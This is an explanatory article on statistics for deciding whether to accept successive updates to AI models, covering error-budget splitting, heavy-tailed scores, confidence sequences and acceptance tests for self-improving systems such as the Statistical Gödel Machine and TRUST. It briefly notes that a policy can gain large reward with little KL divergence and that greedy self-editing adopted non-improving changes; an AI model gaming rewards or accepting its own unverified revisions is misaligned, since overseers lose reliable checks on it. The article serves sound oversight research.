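Suppose a lab updates a model every week and runs a fresh held-out test with a 5% error rate each time. If every candidate were slightly worse than the model it would replace, and each passed 5% of the time, the lab would have a 93% chance of adopting at least one bad update in a year. Each test is valid, but its 5% guarantee doesn't cover the whole year. The usual remedy is to give each test a smaller share of a fixed total error probability, but with heavy tails this can require far more data.

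### Sharing out the error

Let δ be the highest acceptable probability of ever adopting an update that isn't an improvement. Before the k-th test, the lab sets that test's error level, δ_k, and the levels must add up to at most δ. Two common choices are δ/2^k and δ/[k(k + 1)], which allow any number of tests. If the lab knows it will run K tests, it can use δ/K for each.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that the probability of wrongly passing any candidate is at most δ, even when each candidate depends on all the earlier results. As with a single held-out test, the k-th test on fresh data wrongly passes its candidate with probability at most δ_k, and the δ_k add up to at most δ. The tests don't have to be independent, but the count must include every attempt, even failed and interrupted ones, so restarting it after a crash would break the guarantee.

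The table gives the two-sided margin of three methods as a multiple of σ/√n, for a total δ of 0.1.

| Test | Error level | Chebyshev | Catoni | Normal data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st, either rule | 0.05 | 4.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 10th, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.00091 | 33 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| 10th, δ/2^k | 0.000098 | 101 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 20th, δ/[k(k + 1)] | 0.00024 | 65 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20th, δ/2^k | 0.000000095 | 3,238 | 5.8 | 5.3 |

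If the kth test is allowed a failure probability of δ/2^k, Chebyshev's inequality requires 512 times as much data for the tenth test as for the first to reach the same margin, while Catoni's estimator requires only 2.7 times as much. Robust estimators are therefore much more useful for a long series of updates than for a single test at δ = 0.1, provided the lab knows an upper bound on the variance.

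A t-interval appears to need even less data, but it becomes less reliable as δ shrinks because it relies on the normal approximation farther out in the tail. With 4,000 samples and a skewness of only 1, Hall's expansion gives a t-based upper bound an error rate about 2% above nominal at δ = 0.1 and about 30% above nominal at the tenth level, δ = 0.000098.

Smaller error levels also increase the minimum number of samples needed to detect rare harm. In the example where one response in several thousand carries a penalty of 10,000, any valid test needs at least 23,000 samples at δ = 0.1 and about 92,000 at the tenth error level.

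Even with bounded scores, dividing the allowed error probability among successive tests makes it harder to accept good updates. Wu and colleagues calculate the effect for a candidate that wins 55% of comparisons, with at most 512 comparisons per test. Their test accepts this candidate 28.7% of the time at a level of 0.05. If the kth test uses a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)], the tenth test accepts it only 4.6% of the time. No test at that level could accept it more than 14.6% of the time, so most of the loss is unavoidable without more data.

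### Keeping the best of many candidates

A training run often produces many candidates, such as saved checkpoints, and a lab may score them all and keep the one with the highest score. That score is then too high on average, because the choice favours candidates whose scores were raised by chance errors.

Zhang and colleagues show how the tail affects this bias. The expected largest of n sub-Weibull values grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ), and independent Weibull variables reach that rate. For n = 1,000, (ln n)^(1/θ) is about 2.6 when θ is 2 and about 48 when θ is 0.5. It is fairer to compare growth within each class, because the rate leaves out constants and each distribution has its own scale. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the rate by 1.7 when θ is 2 and by 9 when θ is 0.5.

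Each candidate's score is usually an average over many responses. Averaging helps a lot if the variance is finite. Suppose 1,000 equally good candidates each write 4,000 responses, and the scores follow a Weibull distribution with shape 1/2, whose mean is 2. The averages are then close to normal, and the highest is only about 0.24 above the true mean. If the scores instead follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, which has a mean of 3 and infinite variance, the largest of the four million scores typically raises its candidate's average by about 8, so the lab would almost certainly pick a candidate because of one response.

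If the scores are sub-Gaussian, limiting how strongly the choice depends on them limits selection bias. The standard measure of this dependence is mutual information, I, the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution of choice and scores and the one they would have if they were independent. The bias is at most σ√(2I), where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter of the scores.

Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this approach fails. A selector keeps the highest of n scores with probability c/ln n, for some constant c, and otherwise picks one at random. The table shows the bias for c = 1, in standard deviations of a single score.

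| Number of scores | Mutual information | Bias, Weibull with shape 1/2 | Bias, normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 1 million | 0.74 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| 1 trillion | 0.84 | 6.4 | 0.26 |

The mutual information stays below 1, while the bias grows without limit for the heavy-tailed scores and shrinks for normally distributed ones. The same weakness lets a policy gain a large reward with almost no KL divergence.

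Testing the winner once on fresh data removes the selection bias, no matter how heavy the tail is. Alternatively, one can compute a bound for every candidate at level δ/n. With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.1, each level is 0.0001, so the multipliers are almost the same as for the tenth update under δ/2^k.

### Stopping a test early

A lab may also want to monitor results as they arrive and stop as soon as the answer looks clear. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance. If the lab recomputes the interval after every response, the probability that at least one interval has missed the true mean keeps rising, and it approaches 100% if monitoring continues indefinitely.

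A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … that satisfies

Pr( μ is in C_t for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ

so the lab can stop at any time, for any reason that depends on the data so far, and the current interval is still valid.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct these sequences from a game. For each possible mean m between 0 and 1, a statistician starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the mean is m. Before each score x, the statistician chooses a stake λ, and the score then multiplies the wealth by

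1 + λ(x − m)

If the mean is m, this factor averages 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence at time t contains every m for which the wealth hasn't yet reached 1/δ.

The same game gives a simple acceptance test. Each comparison counts as +1 if the new policy wins and −1 if it loses, and m is 0. The stake is always 0.2, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.2 and each loss by 0.8. At δ = 0.1, the policy passes after 13 straight wins. At the tenth level under δ/2^k, it needs 51 straight wins. Wu and colleagues use this stake in some of their simulations and note as a weakness that the logarithm of the wealth rises on average only if the win rate is above about 55%. A smaller stake could detect smaller improvements, but more slowly.

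Betting requires bounded scores because the statistician's wealth must never become negative. To get an upper bound on a mean cost, the statistician bets that the mean is below m, and a single very large cost could then make the wealth negative. As with the truncated empirical Bernstein bound, a lower bound on a non-negative quantity doesn't have this problem.

In *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, Wang and Ramdas allow unbounded scores if the lab knows an upper limit σ² on the variance. Each score now multiplies the wealth by

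exp( ψ(λ(x − m)) − λ²σ²/2 )

where ψ is Catoni's compression function. By the inequality behind Catoni's estimator, exp(ψ(λ(x − m))) averages at most 1 + λ²σ²/2 when the mean is m. That is less than exp(λ²σ²/2), so the wealth again doesn't grow on average. A second game with −ψ in place of ψ covers errors in the other direction.

Wang and Ramdas monitored samples of up to 800 values from a t-distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The error rate of Catoni's ordinary interval soon exceeded the allowed 5%, while the confidence sequences stayed within it. Splitting δ over every possible sample size would also make the ordinary interval safe, but it wastes data because successive intervals are nearly identical. In one comparison, the lower bound rose above zero after 880 samples with that approach and after 246 with the Catoni-style sequence.

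Being able to stop early requires moderately wider confidence intervals. For sub-Gaussian scores with a known scale, a 95% confidence sequence due to Robbins extends 4.1 standard errors on each side at 10,000 samples, compared with 2.7 for the corresponding bound for a fixed sample size.

Other versions still need an assumption about tails, though a different one. Wang and Ramdas's extension to infinite variance and *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022) both require the lab to know a bound on some moment of order between 1 and 2. For lighter tails, *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) aims for intervals that eventually become as narrow as those for normal data, but it assumes a known sub-Gaussian scale. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) also points out that an error bound containing an unknown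 scale isn't yet a usable interval.

A lab that uses confidence sequences still has to divide δ among its updates, because each sequence covers only repeated looks at one update. Standard confidence sequences also assume that the expected score stays constant during the test, so the lab can't combine the scores of successive policies into one sequence.

### Acceptance tests for self-improving systems

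Several groups have recently applied these methods to systems that revise themselves repeatedly, often by editing prompts or tools instead of weights. The simplest rule, greedy acceptance, keeps any revision that scores higher on a validation set. In an experiment in *PACE* (2026) with a small model and noisy scores, greedy acceptance adopted about 15 edits per run, and accuracy on held-out tasks fell below its starting level. A betting test adopted almost no edits, and accuracy stayed the same. However, that test limits the error for each update separately, not for the whole run.

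Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser check during training. They compare the latest batch's mean reward with the mean of recent batches, divide the difference by those batches' standard deviation, and reinforce the previous update if the result is positive. Using this check improved accuracy on several reasoning tasks, but the check has no stated error probability. If the policy hadn't changed, the result would be positive about half the time.

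Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The Statistical Gödel Machine, by Wu and colleagues, replaces the proof with a statistical test and divides δ among the attempts. Its main tests use betting, Hoeffding's inequality or an exact binomial calculation, and scores must lie between 0 and 1. In a demonstration on image classification, the first update raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 paired comparisons and passed, while the second lowered it by 0.016 points and failed.

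They also report older experiments in which the bounds were useless. In one, 25 paired training runs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, gave a mean gain of 2.35 percentage points but an empirical Bernstein lower bound of −79.66. With 30 pairs, the gain was 2.22 and the bound −66.12. Wu and colleagues didn't recheck how the original experiment computed these bounds, but heavy tails are an unlikely explanation. The gap between gain and bound fell from 82.0 to 68.3 points, almost exactly in proportion to 1/(n − 1), as the bound's range term does. This term allows for the full possible range of accuracies, and with so few runs it outweighs everything in the data.

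Sharing the allowed error across the whole run also prevented little harm. In four sets of simulations, 3.4% to 4.0% of runs accepted at least one non-improving update when each update was tested separately at the 5% level. Sharing the error lowered this to at most 0.2%, but nearly all of the errors it prevented were updates with exactly zero effect. The stricter rule also rejected useful updates, so it ended with lower performance in every set.

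In *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, Liu and Xiong (2026) train a policy that decides which language-model agents to call and what each may read. In round k, they fit several candidate updates, collect fresh data under the current policy, and compute empirical Bernstein lower bounds on each candidate's gain, with a total error probability of δ/2^k. They adopt the candidate with the highest bound if that bound is positive.

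This method reweights old data, which would usually produce enormous likelihood ratios. Liu and Xiong prevent that by setting each new probability to the old one times a factor between 1 − η and 1 + η, where η is at most 1. Their rewards are also bounded, and each episode contains only a few decisions. With five decisions, the ratio for a whole episode can't exceed 32. The same limit applied to 1,000 tokens would allow a ratio as large as 2^1,000, so the method doesn't transfer directly to long responses.

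In 6,000 validation runs on small tasks with known answers, the procedure never accepted a harmful candidate. The language-model experiments used a betting bound instead of the Bernstein bound and ran for only one round, so they didn't test sharing δ across updates.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that limits a different error, the expected share of accepted updates that reduce performance by at least a tolerance ε. The error level for the next test rises with the number of updates already accepted, because one mistake is then a smaller share of the total. The method uses betting on scores between 0 and 1.

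In a comparison of acceptance rules over 30 rounds on three benchmarks with two models, an average of 45.6% of the updates that greedy acceptance adopted brought no improvement, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. TRUST also had the higher average final score. An empirical Bernstein version of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted no updates, and a Hoeffding version accepted only three across all runs, largely because of the sample size. With 200 validation tasks, Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed gain of about 17 points at an error level of 0.05, even before that level is divided among successive tests.

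TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than its results. The settings allowed up to 30% of accepted updates, on average, to lose 10 points or more. The proof also assumes a limit on how much reusing validation tasks inflates scores, and Gao, Qi and Cui have no method for estimating that limit from data.

If each update may lose up to 2 points on a category of task compared with the current version, 20 updates may lose 40. Hamm and Zhang's method, TAME, prevents this by comparing every candidate with the starting version or with the best level reached so far. With a tolerance of η for each category, the total loss is at most η plus twice the estimation error, however many updates the system accepts. A separate margin on the average score ensures that each accepted update raises that average. TAME uses Hoeffding's inequality, so it too requires scores between 0 and 1.

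They also show that one test set can be reused safely if the system learns only whether each candidate passed. Over T tests with at most k acceptances, there are at most (T + 1)^k possible histories, and a bound that covers all of them remains valid. With 100 tests and 10 acceptances, this adds about 46 to the logarithm in Hoeffding's margin. At a 5% error level, the test set must then be about 16 times as large as for one test, which is still far less data than 100 fresh sets. The increase is this small because Hoeffding's margin grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, where δ is the error level. Under Chebyshev's inequality, the required data would grow by a factor of about 10^20.

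| Method | Bound | Bounded scores? | What it controls over the sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | betting, Hoeffding or exact binomial | yes | the chance of ever adopting a non-improving update |
| Certified update selection | empirical Bernstein or betting | yes, and bounded likelihood ratios | the chance of ever adopting a worse policy |
| TRUST | betting, with a correction for reused tasks | yes | the expected share of adopted updates that lose at least ε |
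| TAME | Hoeffding | yes | the chance that the average falls or a category loses more than its limit |

All four methods avoid heavy tails by assuming bounded scores. To use them with raw scores from a learned reward model, a lab would need a known cap on those scores. Clipping would provide one, but the certificate would then cover only the gain in clipped scores, as Wu and colleagues warn.

### Each update can change the tail

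A lab cannot safely avoid a cap by estimating the variance or tail parameter once, from the original policy's responses, and reusing it in every later test, because training can lengthen the tail a little in every round.

Suppose the original scores have an exponential tail with scale s, and each round fully optimises the reward with a KL penalty of strength β = 10s, measured from the previous round's policy. After k rounds, the scale is

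s / (1 − k/10)

The first round lengthens the tail by only 11%, which a lab could easily overlook. The tail is twice its original length after five rounds and ten times its original length after nine. In the tenth round, only the cap on the scores limits its length. If all the scores follow this exponential distribution, a Catoni interval that still uses the original standard deviation is too narrow by a factor of ten after nine rounds.

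Measuring the tail again after each update is better, but the new sample can miss a rare kind of response that the update introduced. A known range of scores is safer because the scoring rule sets it, so updating the policy doesn't change it. A bound based on that range is valid for each new policy as long as the rule stays the same and every candidate policy generates fresh responses for its test.

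Deploying an update may also change the prompts. A model that improves at programming may attract more programming questions, which changes the distribution its average score depends on. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) addresses this by running the old and new versions on the same tasks and subtracting a correction for the effect of deployment. The correction requires a known limit on that effect, and the paper doesn't prove that the combined procedure is safe. Wu and colleagues require a new validity argument whenever the distribution changes, and they note that dividing time into periods with separate error budgets doesn't solve the problem by itself.
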